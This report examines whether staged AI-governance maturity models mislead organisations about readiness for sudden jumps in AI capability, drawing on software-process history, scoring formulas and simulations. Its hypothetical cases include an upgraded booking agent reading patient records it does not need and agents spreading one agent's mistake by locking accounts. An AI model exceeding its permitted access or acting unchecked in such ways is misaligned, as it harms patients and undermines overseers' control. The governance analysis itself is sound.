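# Do staged maturity models mislead about readiness for sudden jumps in AI capability?

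## What maturity ladders measure and what counts as a capability jump

A maturity model is a scale that rates how well an organisation does some kind of work. It has ordered stages, usually five, that run from improvised to continuously improving, and organisations are usually advised to climb one stage at a time. Managers have used such scales since the 1980s, first for software and later for security and privacy. Many now use them for AI governance, meaning the policies, risk assessments, monitoring and lines of responsibility by which an organisation controls the AI it builds or buys. Because "model" can also mean an AI system, this report uses "maturity ladder" for the scale and "stage score" for an organisation's rating on a given date.

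Suppose an assessor rates a city's health department at level 3 of 5, and a month later a developer releases an AI model much more capable than its last one. The department's staff start using it, and so do people who break into public networks for money. How much the department can infer from its rating about its chances of coping depends on what the assessor looked at, and on how large and fast the advance is compared with what the department had reason to expect.

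### From software contracts to AI governance

Staged maturity models began in quality management. Philip Crosby's *Quality Is Free* (1979) described five stages by which companies take up quality practices, and Ron Radice and colleagues at IBM, working under Watts Humphrey, adapted the stages to software. In 1986 Humphrey took the scheme to the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University that the US Department of Defense sponsors. The federal government wanted a way to judge its software contractors when projects in many organisations ran very late and cost twice what was planned. The institute set out five process levels in *Characterizing the Software Process* (1987). *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1* (1993), by Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, describes the fuller version.

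The Software Engineering Institute's *Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), Version 1.1* (2001) covered systems engineering as well as software. The General Services Administration (GSA), which supports other US government agencies, later based its stages for AI work on the CMMI levels, according to GSA's *Organizational maturity areas*.

| Level | Usual name | Paulk and colleagues, on software | GSA, on AI work |
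|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Initial | Improvised work; success depends on individuals | Unpredictable, poorly controlled process |
| 2 | Repeatable | Basic project management, so that teams can repeat earlier successes | Documented steps with consistent results, often reactive |
| 3 | Defined | One standard process, which each project tailors | Documented, standardised processes that improve over time |
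| 4 | Managed | Detailed measurement of process and product quality | Effective measurement and management by evidence |
| 5 | Optimizing | Constant improvement from data and from trials of new ideas | Constant improvement, both incremental and innovative |

Paulk and colleagues based their maturity model on "many small, evolutionary steps rather than revolutionary innovations". Each level above the first has its own "key process areas", eighteen in all, such as project planning at level 2, peer review at level 3 and defect prevention at level 5. An organisation reaches a level only when it meets every goal in every area for that level, so excellent training cannot make up for poor planning. Moving from level 1 to level 2 can take several years, and each later move takes about two. They advised against skipping a level because a firm that writes an engineering process before it has disciplined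 management will drop the process under deadline pressure.

Technology change management, which is relevant to sudden change, belongs to level 5 of this scheme. So few software organisations had reached that level by 1993 that Paulk and colleagues described it partly by analogy with other industries. They also expressed both the worry and the hope that people now have about AI ladders. They conceded that new technologies make results more variable in unprecedented systems, but they expected mature practices to reveal problems earlier even then.

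Government bodies and their advisers have since adopted the ladder for AI with few changes. CNA (2025), a research organisation, offers US agencies a maturity model with milestones for moving up gradually. Federal agencies must also produce an "AI adoption maturity assessment", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on AI use and procurement. Both concern how far an agency has progressed in using AI, which is easy to confuse with how well it governs AI.

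### How an assessor arrives at a stage score

*Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024) presents a maturity ladder with its full scoring arithmetic. The ladder is based on the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary set of practices recommended by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The framework has four parts: map the risks, measure them, manage them, and govern the whole effort. The paper turns the framework into 60 statements under nine topics. A typical statement is that the company regularly evaluates and documents security issues in its AI system. The assessor can score every statement or, to save time, only the nine topics. Either way, the assessor gives evidence and proceeds as follows.

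1. Rate three things as low, medium or high. Coverage is the share of the recommended activities that the company carries out. Robustness is whether it carries them out regularly, systematically, with trained people and enough resources, across the whole business, and in a way that adapts to change. Input diversity is how many kinds of people inside and outside the company have a say.
2. Count one point for low, two for medium and three for high, and add them up.
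3. Convert the total to a score: 3 points give a 1, 4 or 5 points a 2, 6 or 7 points a 3, 8 points a 4, and 9 points a 5.
4. Average the scores that fall under each of the four parts of the NIST framework.

As a demonstration, Dotan and colleagues scored two companies on measuring risk, using one public document from each. The standards that Duolingo, a language-learning company, wrote for its English test rated high on coverage, medium on robustness and low on input diversity, for a total of six points and a score of 3. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety*, a text of about 1,200 words from April 2023, rated low on all three and scored 1. It covered performance and privacy but not fairness or copyright.

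After the scoring, in December 2023, OpenAI published a 27-page framework for catastrophic risks. Dotan and colleagues judged that it suggested highly robust plans, but only for that one area of risk. A reader could not have predicted those plans from the score of 1. Equally, a company could earn a 5 for its work on fairness, privacy and copyright without having considered catastrophic risks at all.

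Companies with different strengths can also get the same score of 3 on this ladder. The ability to adapt to change is one of six ideals within robustness, which is itself one of three ratings. A company with high coverage, high input diversity and low robustness gets seven points and scores a 3, and a company with medium marks throughout also scores a 3. Several of the 60 statements concern sudden change, including one about having a plan to address unexpected risks as they come up and another about having a mechanism to shut a system down. But the assessor can complete all 60 without recording how long any of these measures takes.

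Averaging loses more detail. A company that scores 5 on three statements and 1 on a fourth, about its response to incidents, averages 4. Under an all-or-nothing rule like that of Paulk and colleagues, the low score would keep the company from reaching a higher level. *RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026) applies a similar rule to AI technologies rather than organisations. If there is evidence of a weakness in any dimension, such as the data or the legal basis, that weakness caps the technology's level. Applied to the company, this rule would give it a 1. For emergencies, the lowest score seems a better guide than the average, because a response that depends on several steps fails if any one of them fails.

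Dotan and colleagues acknowledge their method's limits. They expect different assessors to reach very different scores, and they doubt that organisations will know how to interpret an aggregate score. They also chose to rate process rather than results, so the assessor records whether a company checks its system for bias but not how biased the system is. Unlike most ladders, their model does not prescribe an order of progress. They point out that Microsoft's ladder puts senior management's support at the last stage, whereas in a small firm the founder is often the one who starts the work.

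### What the stage follows in practice

In another recent framework, a firm's stage depends on how it uses AI. The US Treasury released this risk management framework for financial services in February 2026, adapting it from the NIST framework. *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* presents it as a flexible tool for institutions of any size. According to *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026), by KPMG, a consultancy that contributed to the work, a firm answers a questionnaire about itself and is placed in one of four stages: Initial, Minimal, Evolving or Embedded. These range from Initial, where AI plays no part in critical functions, to Embedded, where it makes autonomous decisions with sensitive data. The number of control objectives that apply, each a policy, process or operational step to address a risk, rises from 21 at the first stage to 230 at the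 last.

This is proportionate and spares a small credit union paperwork, but it makes the stage depend on the firm's own use of AI. The release of a much stronger model therefore does not change any firm's stage. A bank that hardly uses AI has the same 21 objectives after the release as before, even if the new model gives attackers better tools. The bank's ordinary security rules still apply, because the framework supplements existing risk management, but its AI stage does not show whether those rules are enough.

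Moran (2026), in *AI Governance Maturity Model*, sets out five stages for health departments like the one in the opening example, on behalf of the Public Health Foundation, a private body. A department at stage 3 is learning about the potential benefits of AI and has started to list the AI tools it has, but its governance is still reactive and uncoordinated. It defines who responds when something goes wrong only at stage 5. A 3 on this ladder therefore gives the department fairly clear grounds for concern, whereas a 3 on the GSA's ladder would mean documented, standardised processes. Neither description includes how quickly a department acts. Moran does recommend reviewing AI governance every quarter, but if a model came out the week after a review, the next review would be nearly three months away.

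### Measuring a jump

A capability jump is an advance well above the earlier trend. The usual way to size one is to ask how much past progress it equals. Fit a line to earlier scores on some test, read off the score that the line predicts for the date of the new result, and divide the surplus by the yearly slope of the line:

**jump in years = (observed score − predicted score) ÷ yearly slope of the trend**

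If scores on an index have been rising by 12 points a year, and a new model scores 156 when the trend predicts 150, the jump is 6 ÷ 12, or half a year of progress. Multiplying by 12 months per year puts the model six months ahead of the trend.

The best-known application is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020), which examines the history of technology for clues about AI. In its worked example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago, had been gaining two units a year, and now reaches 800. The trend would have put it at 610, so the jump is 190 units, or 95 years of progress at the earlier rate.

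AI Impacts classed a jump as moderate if it equaled at least ten years of progress and large if it equaled at least a hundred. Researchers then judged whether it was robust, meaning a clear departure from a well-formed trend. They examined 38 trends, chosen because they looked likely to contain jumps. Twenty had at least one jump of ten years or more, and ten events produced a robust jump of over a hundred years. Among explosives, nuclear weapons made the largest jump, about 7,000 years of progress in energy released per unit of weight. Because of how AI Impacts chose the trends, these figures are at best an upper limit for technology in general.

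Neither of the two AI cases in the study met its standard. AlexNet, the neural network whose success at recognising images in 2012 turned the field towards deep learning, was no more than ten years ahead of its trend. Chess programs had no ten-year jump between 1984 and 2018. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* points to a jump in computer chess in 2007, but of only a little over five years. A standard that excludes AlexNet is a good one for historians, but it is less obviously useful to someone who had to plan for what AlexNet started.

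The result also depends on choices that the formula doesn't specify, such as the shape of the trend and the date given to each advance. The *Great Eastern*, a giant nineteenth-century steamship, was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if they had been following a steeper, hyperbolic curve. When records show only that an advance came between 2010 and 2015, AI Impacts (2019) dates it to 2015. The later date makes the jump look smaller because the trend has had longer to catch up. Dating an AI model by its release has the same effect if the developer held back the finished model for months.

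A jump is different from a trend break, which is a lasting change in the rate of progress. Superconductors had both. In 1987 a new material raised the maximum temperature at which superconductivity occurs by the equivalent of 140 years of progress, and around then the yearly gain rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin. Often only one happens, as when a single result stands above a trend that then continues as before, or when the trend steepens without any one result standing out.

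### An advance faster than the response

For governance, it is more useful to compare a jump with response time, the time an organisation needs to put an adequate safeguard in place once warned. Suppose the health department expects a certain ability to arrive in a year and needs nine months to prepare for it. If the ability arrives on schedule, the department has three months to spare. If it arrives six months early, the department goes three months without protection. AI Impacts would not count this as a jump, because its threshold is ten years.

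This looser standard also includes progress that is fast but continuous. Writers on the future of AI distinguish this from discontinuous progress. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, for instance, tries to spell out the practical differences between a discontinuous takeoff and a fast, continuous one. The difference is small for an organisation that is still drafting its policy, because it is late in either case.

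The Cyber Risk Institute is the coalition of financial firms behind the framework that the Treasury released. Its *Response to Consultation*, a submission on responsible AI adoption in finance, warns that advanced models find weaknesses in computer systems so quickly that manual patching cannot keep up. Risk managers then have to make decisions faster than their committees and procedures allow. The two years that Paulk and colleagues gave for a typical step up the software ladder look very long by comparison. An AI governance team may well climb faster than a defence contractor did in 1993, but if the practice it needs is two levels up, it is unlikely to get there in time.

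Surprises of this kind have several distinct sources, and the formula picks up some of them much better than others.

- An ability may appear abruptly as developers train larger models, after smaller ones gave little sign of it. Researchers call this emergence. An average over many tests can miss it, because one new ability barely moves the average.
- A developer may take an unusually large step between one release and the next. This is the case that the formula fits best.
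- Somebody may give an existing model better tools, or train it further, so that it gains abilities it lacked at release. An organisation that assesses models only when they come out will not see this happen.
- Smooth progress may cross a threshold of harm. One model has almost enough skill to help with a serious attack, its successor has just enough, and both lie exactly on the trend. The jump is zero and the danger is new, which is why some developers have tied safeguards to stated levels of ability, as Anthropic did with its AI Safety Levels.
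- AI may speed up AI research itself. That produces a trend break, and a forecaster who keeps to the old line will find one model after another arriving early, each by more than the last.

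## The case for staged maturity models

An organisation cannot prepare separately for every kind of surprise. Defenders of staged maturity models argue that moving up the stages builds general abilities that are useful whatever the surprise. Examples include knowing which AI systems the organisation runs and who may switch them off.

### Why the order matters

A health department can't monitor an AI system that it doesn't know it has, and nobody is responsible for containing a system without an owner when it goes wrong. *How enterprises can control AI agent sprawl*, from the technology services company Infosys, argues that without an accurate inventory, a business cannot reliably tell who owns an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own), review what it has access to or retire it.

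*The AI Maturity Pyramid*, an article from the business school INSEAD, extends the argument to whole companies. In its model, AI first helps individuals, then teams, then core processes, and at the fourth level it changes how the company makes money. That level "cannot be mandated into existence" because it depends on data, skills and redesigned work that take years to build. The bank DBS, for example, began building AI and data into its operations in 2014 and only later launched online marketplaces for cars, property and travel.

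The article's other main example is Yinson, an energy infrastructure company that got staff across the business using AI before it redesigned its processes. INSEAD Knowledge argues that Yinson would have stalled if it had started with a large bet on a new business model. That is plausible, but the article doesn't compare Yinson with a company that started that way, and Yinson has not yet reached the fourth level. The pyramid also covers the use of AI, not control over it. Still, the reasoning carries over fairly well, because a board can order a shutdown procedure in an afternoon without having staff who know how to carry it out.

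Even *Strategic leapfrogging* (Hoque and Scade, 2026), which argues that firms should move past maturity models, calls methodical, step-by-step work the safest way to manage major technological change. The argument from order shows that some practices depend on others, but this does not establish a single sequence of five stages. For example, to write a shutdown procedure for its most dangerous system, a department has to know about that system, but it does not need a complete inventory first.

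### What happened when software firms climbed

The best evidence that climbing pays comes from software. Herbsleb, Carleton and colleagues (1994), in *Benefits of CMM-Based Software Process Improvement*, gathered data from 13 organisations that were using the Capability Maturity Model for software. The researchers worked for its creator, the Software Engineering Institute. Because the organisations had been at it for anything from one to nine years, they converted each gain into a compound yearly rate:

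**yearly gain = (final value ÷ starting value)^(1 ÷ years) − 1**

Tripling productivity over three years therefore counts as a gain of 44% a year.

| Measure | Organisations with data | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain in productivity | 4 | 9–67% | 35% |
| Yearly gain in defects found before testing | 3 | 6–25% | 22% |
| Yearly cut in development time | 2 | 15–23% | 19% |
| Yearly cut in defects reported after release | 5 | 10–94% | 39% |
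| Value returned per dollar spent | 5 | $4.00–8.80 | $5.00 |

These are large effects from very few organisations, and the sample favoured success. The institute had approached 20 early adopters, and seven dropped out, some because they could not release their data. The remaining 13 had all had good experiences, and the figures came from divisions and projects that had done well. Other changes also contributed to the gains. One firm's productivity gain of 58% a year fell to 28% when code reused from earlier products was excluded. Herbsleb and colleagues acknowledged these problems and took their results as a sign of what is possible in a favourable environment.

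The institute's later studies were broader but had related weaknesses. *After the Appraisal* (1995), a survey of a wider range of software organisations, linked maturity to better products and more reliable schedules, but the respondents were judging their own organisations. For a later version of the model, the Software Engineering Institute (2004) used results that 23 organisations had presented at conferences or sent in directly, which firms with disappointing results had little reason to do.

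University researchers Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter got around part of this problem by studying 30 products from one large IT firm (*Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort*, 2000). They found that higher maturity took extra effort but improved quality, and that the better quality saved enough work that, on balance, the firm finished its products sooner and with less total effort.

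For governance, it matters more whether maturity prevents serious failures or only trivial ones. Over nine years, Hewlett-Packard cut its total defects by a factor of six, but its critical and serious defects by a factor of only two and a half. *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?* (Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter, 2011) reports a better result from 7,545 defects in one inventory management system, which a single firm developed over twenty years while rising from level 1 to level 5. On large projects, the share of development defects that were severe fell from 69% at level 1 to 44% at level 5. On highly complex projects it fell from 66% to 45%, while on simple ones it hardly changed. Among defects that users found after release, each extra level lowered the severe share by roughly 14 percentage points.

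This evidence comes from one firm, and its maturity level mostly rose with time, so better tools may explain some of the improvement. The researchers did check the teams' experience, turnover and size, and none had a significant effect.

Harter and colleagues also compared clear requirements with vague ones, which is the closest their study comes to the problem of a capability jump. When customers had said clearly what they wanted, the severe share in development fell from 64% at level 1 to 47% at level 5. When requirements were vague, maturity made little difference. An unexpected AI ability leaves an organisation with very vague requirements, because nobody has yet worked out what handling it safely would involve. But the benefit after release was about the same for clear and vague requirements, so the study gives defenders of maturity models some support even when requirements are vague.

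Defenders of staged models can also point to Agrawal and Chari, who studied 37 level 5 projects at four organisations. Most of the factors that earlier researchers had linked to effort, quality and development time mattered less in these projects. This may be because mature processes even out the differences between easy and hard projects, but the study included only level 5 projects, so it cannot show how much firms at lower levels would have struggled.

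### Capacity that carries over

A capability jump is more like an emergency than a planned software project. Defenders of staged models can cite the emergency over Log4j, a free logging component in much business software. A flaw in it that became public in late 2021 let attackers take over machines, and organisations everywhere had to find and fix their copies quickly.

The Cyber Safety Review Board (2022), a US government panel, investigated the response to the Log4j vulnerability. Industrial Cyber's *CSRB report not aware of any significant Log4j-based attacks on critical infrastructure* reported that the organisations that coped best knew where they used Log4j and had mature processes for managing their assets, assessing risk and mobilising people. Few organisations could respond this way, or as fast as the situation required. One federal department spent 33,000 hours on its response,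 according to ASIS International's *The Long Tail of Log4j*, which is over 16 years of full-time work for one person. Among other things, the board recommended that organisations learn to keep an accurate inventory of their technology.

The finding fits the defenders' case closely, but it rests on what experts told the Board. The Board had no stage scores to compare with response times. People who already know that an organisation coped well may call its processes mature for that reason.

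Suppose a health department uses an AI agent to book appointments, and one night the supplier replaces the agent's model with a much stronger one. The next morning, staff notice that the agent has started writing its own database queries and can read patient records it does not need.

With an inventory, the department can look up which of its other services use the same model, what data those services can access and who to call at the supplier. Otherwise somebody has to phone the clinics, and will probably miss the tool that one clinic bought on its own.

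Then someone has to choose between cancelling a day's appointments and leaving the records exposed. The department can act within minutes if it has already named a person with the authority to make that choice; otherwise, the decision may have to wait for a committee meeting.

A tested shutdown procedure helps staff carry out a decision to shut down the agent. Staff who have practised withdrawing the agent's access know how long it takes and that they must open the phone line for bookings first. An untested procedure may leave out a second set of passwords, and staff might not discover this until the middle of an incident.

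The transfer argument is the best one that defenders of maturity models have, because nobody in this story had to predict what the new AI model could do. The argument is weaker when the danger comes from outside the department. If criminals are using the new AI model to break into networks, the inventory shows which machines are exposed and the person in charge can disconnect them, but the department cannot switch off the attackers' model.

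A ladder can also set deadlines for these measures, though many do not. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (Prakash, Lind and Sisodia, 2026) includes a deadline for withdrawing a retired agent's access in its four-level ladder for hospitals that use AI agents. A hospital that typically takes more than 30 days is at level 1. The limit is 14 days for level 2, seven days for level 3 and 48 hours for level 4. The hospital must also meet six other targets for each level.

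### A scale that others can read

Boards and regulators rarely have time to read all of an organisation's policies. A common scale lets them compare organisations, which was the original purpose of the software ladder. Christine Ashton, chief information officer at the software company SUSE, considers giving teams a common language one of the most important uses of maturity models.

A target level can also attract money. In 1990, an assessment put software development at the Phoenix site of Bull HN, a computer company, at level 1. The company was making severe job cuts, but reaching level 2 was one of its executives' goals. The site raised training to about 67 hours per person per year and gave its process group about 2% of development budgets. Herbsleb and colleagues say that the site reached level 2 about two years later and that customers reported 7–10% fewer defects each year.

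The scoring method can also influence spending. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) divides the governance of AI agents into four layers and gives the weakest layer most of the weight in the overall score. An organisation that wants a better score therefore has good reason to fix its weakest layer first.

All of this depends on consistent scores. Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026) tested consistency in *AgentStripes*, using a staged scale that rates AI agents rather than organisations, with language models as judges. When the judges saw the same evidence again, 27 of 30 agents got the same result, but only 11 of 22 did when the evidence changed. A regulator comparing two companies would therefore need the same kinds of evidence from both, or the difference between a 2 and a 3 could come from the choice of documents.

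### Simulated organisations

Much of the numerical evidence in AI governance comes from simulation. *Governing the Agentic Enterprise* (Acharya, 2026) proposes an Agentic AI Governance Maturity Model with five levels and twelve areas of governance, and reports 750 simulations across five business scenarios and all five levels. Compared with level 1, simulated organisations at levels 4 and 5 had 96.4% fewer risk incidents, completed 32.6% more tasks effectively, and scored 94.3% lower on an index of "sprawl", the uncontrolled spread of redundant and unsupervised agents. The differences between levels were statistically significant and very large, with averages more than two standard deviations apart.

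A modeller running a simulation like this has to decide how often things go wrong and how much good governance helps. The computer then draws random events and counts the results. If the modeller assumes that mature organisations catch most problems, they will have fewer incidents in the results. Statistical significance adds little, because it only rules out chance, and the modeller can reduce the role of chance by running the program more times.

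In a similar exercise, Prakash and colleagues simulated three invented hospitals, running each 1,000 times under four kinds of governance. They published their assumptions, including that their own framework would detect 78–92% of problems once fully in place and that a generic one would detect 25–50%. After six simulated months, the medium-sized hospital had 0.12 incidents per agent per month under their framework and 0.24 under the generic one. Much of that gap follows from the assumed detection rates, and they describe their results as projections from a model rather than observed performance.

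Such a model is still useful for working out what its assumptions imply. When the researchers simulated a rollout of their framework that stalled halfway, the incident rate was about two-thirds higher than with a full rollout. Only about a fifth of the simulated hospitals that used the framework reached even level 2 within six months. Both results would help a manager plan a budget.

The simulation provides less evidence about sudden jumps, because it has no event in which agents suddenly gain an ability that the safeguards were not designed for. In the harshest test, problems were 50% more likely and the number of agents grew twice as fast, and the framework still cut incidents by 56% compared with no governance. But the problems were of the same seven kinds as before, such as agents without an owner or agents that drift from their approved role.

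### What defenders concede

Few defenders claim that a maturity score can forecast how an organisation will fare in a sudden jump in AI capability. Ashton calls maturity levels a qualitative indicator, useful mainly when an organisation repeats the assessment, and thinks many areas can safely stay at level 2 or 3. Telukunta and colleagues, who propose their own maturity model, describe earlier ones as measures of whether governance activities exist and how widely an organisation has adopted them. The software maturity model's creators did expect mature firms to predict their costs and schedules better, but those predictions concern familiar work.

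Prakash and colleagues tested whether the indicators behind their levels give early warning of incidents. One indicator was the share of agents without a current owner. In the medium-sized simulated hospital without governance, a higher share tended to precede more incidents a month later (correlation 0.60). In the large hospital, a higher share tended to precede fewer incidents (correlation about −0.47).

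## The case that stage scores mislead when capability jumps

Critics of staged models worry that a good score may give a board false assurance. The board may see a reason to wait, where a low score would have given it a reason to act, and a much stronger AI model could come out in the meantime. Even if the assessor described the organisation's practices accurately, the score cannot support the conclusion about safety that the board draws from it.

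A board that treats a stage score as a sign of readiness takes four things for granted:

- The risks stay roughly the same while the organisation improves.
- The next stage is the right thing to work on next.
- A score stays valid until the next assessment.
- Strengths in one area offset weaknesses in another.

### How a jump breaks the assumptions

A staged maturity model can only reflect what its designers knew about risk when they built it. *Governing Bring Your Own AI* (2026), a maturity model for AI tools that employees bring to work themselves, takes its risk frequencies from 24 studies and advises readers to treat the result as a snapshot of the period it reviewed. If a new AI model lets those tools change company records, when earlier ones could only draft text, a company at the top stage may have excellent defences only against the earlier risks.

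A jump can also change what an organisation should do first. For example, a department at stage 3 of Moran's ladder will work through stage 4 before it decides who responds to incidents, even if the new AI model has made that decision the most urgent.

Mettler (2011), in *Maturity assessment models*, gives a reason to doubt the order of stages when a technology is new. Designers mostly derive their stages from projects that have already succeeded. With an emerging technology, there is no agreed best practice and perhaps no organisation has reached the top stage, so advice about the next step is close to speculation. A large enough jump in capability could put a familiar technology back in that position.

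How often an organisation is assessed also matters. If it is assessed once a year and a jump is equally likely on any day, it will rely on an outdated score for an average of six months after the jump. With quarterly assessments, the average is about six weeks.

### An average that stays the same

Suppose an assessor scores the health department in six areas. Inventory, accountability, staff training, supplier checks and monitoring are all at level 4. Incident containment, meaning the ability to stop a misbehaving AI agent and limit the damage, is at level 1.

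**average = (5 × 4 + 1) ÷ 6 = 3.5**

The department's agents draft letters, which staff check before sending. Level 2 containment, such as a written procedure for switching an agent off the same day, would be enough for this work. The department is one level short of that.

Then the supplier moves the agents to a new model that can change records in several systems and take hundreds of actions before anyone checks them. The department now needs a level 5 shutdown process, one that works within minutes and that staff rehearse and improve after every drill. It is four levels short, but its average score is still 3.5 because none of its practices have changed.

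The five good scores are still useful, because an inventory and good monitoring would help staff notice the problem and find every affected agent. But training in other areas will not help staff stop an agent if nobody knows how.

### Three decades of criticism

Maturity models had critics long before AI agents existed. In *The Immaturity of CMM*, Bach (1994), a process specialist at the commercial software company Borland, attacked the Capability Maturity Model for Software. He argued that it had no theory behind it except that experienced people know what they are doing, so a rival model by other experienced people would be equally credible. He also objected that its supporters had not compared it with alternatives and had published hardly any failures. The productivity figures that Herbsleb and colleagues published the same year have both weaknesses.

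Bach's strongest evidence against the model was that successful companies such as Microsoft, Apple and Borland would probably all have rated level 1, the same as a failed start-up. He also complained of "level envy", where a company pursues a higher level instead of better software. In a 1999 postscript, he attributed the model's popularity to the hope and "illusion of control" it gave managers, although by then he considered its list of issues useful.

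Curtis, one of the CMM's authors, replied in *A Mature View of the CMM* that the model does not forbid organisations from adopting practices from higher levels, though he thought this risky without the right foundations. But he agreed that many organisations were chasing levels. Executives who had called for "Level 5 by 1995!" were settling for level 2 or 3 as the date approached. Curtis wrote that in such a company, everyone at the follow-up assessment wants the higher rating more than to find problems, and the answers are canned. He added that the Software Engineering Institute trained its evaluators to compare bidders by their profiles of strengths and weaknesses, not by their levels. A board that looks only at the overall score is therefore ignoring the advice of the people who built the original model.

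Bach and Curtis also disagreed about IBM's troubled automation project for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Bach had heard from a member of a government audit team that IBM scored high on maturity. Curtis answered that, according to IBM officials, the trouble came from bypassing their own standard processes to meet the customer's unrealistic schedule. His answer is a fair defence of the processes, but it suggests that the score did not show whether IBM would follow them under pressure. A capability jump also puts an organisation under sudden pressure, and a rating of its normal practices is of little use if the organisation then abandons them.

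Academic researchers later made similar complaints. Mettler considered the poor theoretical basis of maturity models the most important criticism, and warned that they can give decision makers a "falsified certainty". In *Set-Theoretic Approach to Maturity Models*, Lasrado (2018) tested the idea of a single path to maturity, using data that included organisations' use of social media. Lasrado used one method to identify conditions that an organisation must meet to reach a stage, and another to find combinations of conditions that lead to high maturity. Several combinations worked equally well. Some practices may therefore be essential even if there is no single correct order for adopting them all.

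AI maturity models have many of the same problems. Sadiq, Safie and colleagues reviewed 15 of them in *Artificial intelligence maturity model* (2021) and found that 13 describe the status quo. Nine of those do only that, while the other four also give guidance on how to improve. Only seven of the 15 had any validation, and the review found no study that had applied an existing AI maturity model. Only two concerned governance. The search ended in September 2020, so it missed the recent models for AI agents, but the largest body of evidence for one of those, Acharya's, comes from simulation.

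McClure and Gerdau (2026) come closer to the problem of jumps in *Why AI Readiness Is an Organizational Learning Problem, Not a Technology Purchase*. They argue that a static checklist records which capabilities an organisation has, but not whether it can learn and adapt. Both are consultants with their own framework to promote, but the point seems right.

There is less evidence that good scores make managers complacent. Neither Bach nor Mettler measured whether organisations with high scores prepared less. McClure and Gerdau cite a Cisco survey of nearly 8,000 senior leaders in which governance readiness fell from 44% to 42% in a year when AI budgets grew. The change is small, but it suggests that executives do not always become more confident as their organisations invest. False assurance is plausible, but nobody has shown how common it is.

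### Whether the safeguards suit the failure

More recently, in August 2026, Telukunta and colleagues argued that checking only whether governance activities exist, as some maturity models do, does not show whether those activities suit the way the system fails.

In a hypothetical case, an IT department runs thousands of AI agents. One agent mistakes a harmless login problem for a stolen password and records this where other agents can read it. The others start locking accounts and cutting off devices, and the people in charge receive thousands of alerts, each plausible on its own. Every agent still looks healthy on the dashboard. The department could have guardrails on each agent, a monitoring system and a review board, and an assessor would give it credit for all three, but it would still need a way to stop one agent's mistake from spreading to the rest.

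A jump can create this mismatch overnight. Human review is a suitable safeguard for an agent that drafts ten letters a day. If a new model lets the agent make ten thousand changes a day, the assessor can still record that human review is in place, but the reviewers can't keep up.

Telukunta and colleagues offer mixed evidence. They examined 62 publicly documented failures of AI agents and concluded that 82% involved more than one of their four layers: the single agent, groups of agents, human supervision and the running of the whole fleet. Language models classified the failures, and the first author settled disagreements. When a model from another company repeated the work, the additional layers that the two models assigned overlapped by only 17% on average, so the 82% figure is shaky. The researchers had expected many failures to originate in groups of agents or in human supervision, but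 they traced 84% to a single agent, partly because they assigned each failure to the earliest layer where a working safeguard would have stopped it.

The objection does not depend on these figures. *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (2026), a stress test of the NIST framework, makes the same distinction in its scoring. An activity earns credit for governance if it improves something like visibility or responsibility. To earn credit for reducing risk, it also needs a concrete mechanism that makes harm less likely or less severe.

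Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026) argue in *Beyond Model Readiness* that a ministry or hospital can be "AI ready" in general and still lack what a particular system requires. One of their two cases is a tool that estimates children's body measurements from photographs, for use in a large public school system. The team had an early model within two months but needed over six more months to expand data collection to other schools, because it had to negotiate approval and access at each site. The team also needed staff to whom schools could refer children the tool flagged. A general maturity score would not have revealed either need.

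### Which faults depend on jumps

Many of these criticisms would hold even if AI progressed steadily, because a maturity model with weak theory and no validation is a poor guide at any time. For *Why Digital Maturity Models Fail* (2025), Breitruck interviewed six managers and consultants who had used such models in digital projects. They complained that the models prescribe capabilities for a target that the organisation cannot easily adjust, and compare the organisation with its peers when it cares more about its own goals. None of these complaints concerns sudden change, though six interviews is a small sample.

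Averaging can also mislead without a jump in capability. The health department was already one level short on containment before the new model arrived, but its average of 3.5 did not show this. Not all ladders have this fault, since the one by Paulk and colleagues does not average scores.

Capability jumps matter most for the assumption that risks are stable. This assumption doesn't have to be strictly true, as long as the organisation improves as fast as the risks grow. Suppose the containment level a department needs rises from 2 to 5 over three years, while the department climbs from 1 to 4. The department is one level short throughout, but the maturity model is still a reasonable guide. If the same rise happens in a day, the department is four levels short and, at one level a year, takes four years to catch up.

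Outdated scores and a fixed order of stages cause some trouble when AI capability improves steadily, and much more after it jumps. Under steady progress, a manager can allow for what will probably change before the next assessment, and a department that follows a poor order still completes every stage eventually. After a jump, that allowance may be far too small, and the department may need to start with the practice that the maturity model puts last.

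### What minimum scores and frequent reviews repair

Defenders can reply that these are faults of bad scoring, and that better scoring already exists. One example is the formula by which Telukunta and colleagues weight the overall score towards the weakest layer:

**overall score = 0.6 × lowest score + 0.4 × average score**

They designed the formula for their four layers, but the same weights would give the health department an overall score of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3.5 = 2.0. Raising containment from level 1 to level 2 would lift that score to 2.7, while raising a strong area from 4 to 5 would lift it only to 2.1. A simple average would rise by the same amount in both cases.

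This fixes the averaging problem, and a board that saw a 2.0 might have acted before the new model came out. But the formula doesn't account for what the new model can do, so the score is the same before and after the release.

| Health department | Before the new model | After the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Score weighted towards the weakest area | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Lowest score | 1 | 1 |
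| Containment level needed | 2 | 5 |
| Shortfall in containment | 1 | 4 |

More frequent assessment has the same limit. An assessor who came back the morning after the release would find the same practices and award the same score of 3.5. Reassessment helps only if the assessor also reconsiders which level the department needs.

What prompts a new assessment also matters. Telukunta and colleagues recommend one every quarter, plus a full one whenever the organisation's AI platform changes materially. *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (2026), which lists "speed asymmetry" among the causes of failure, recommends a rapid review cycle matched to the organisation's pace of AI adoption. Either rule would probably cover the department's new agents if the supplier announces the change, but neither would prompt a review if the department changed nothing and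 criminals started using the new model against it.

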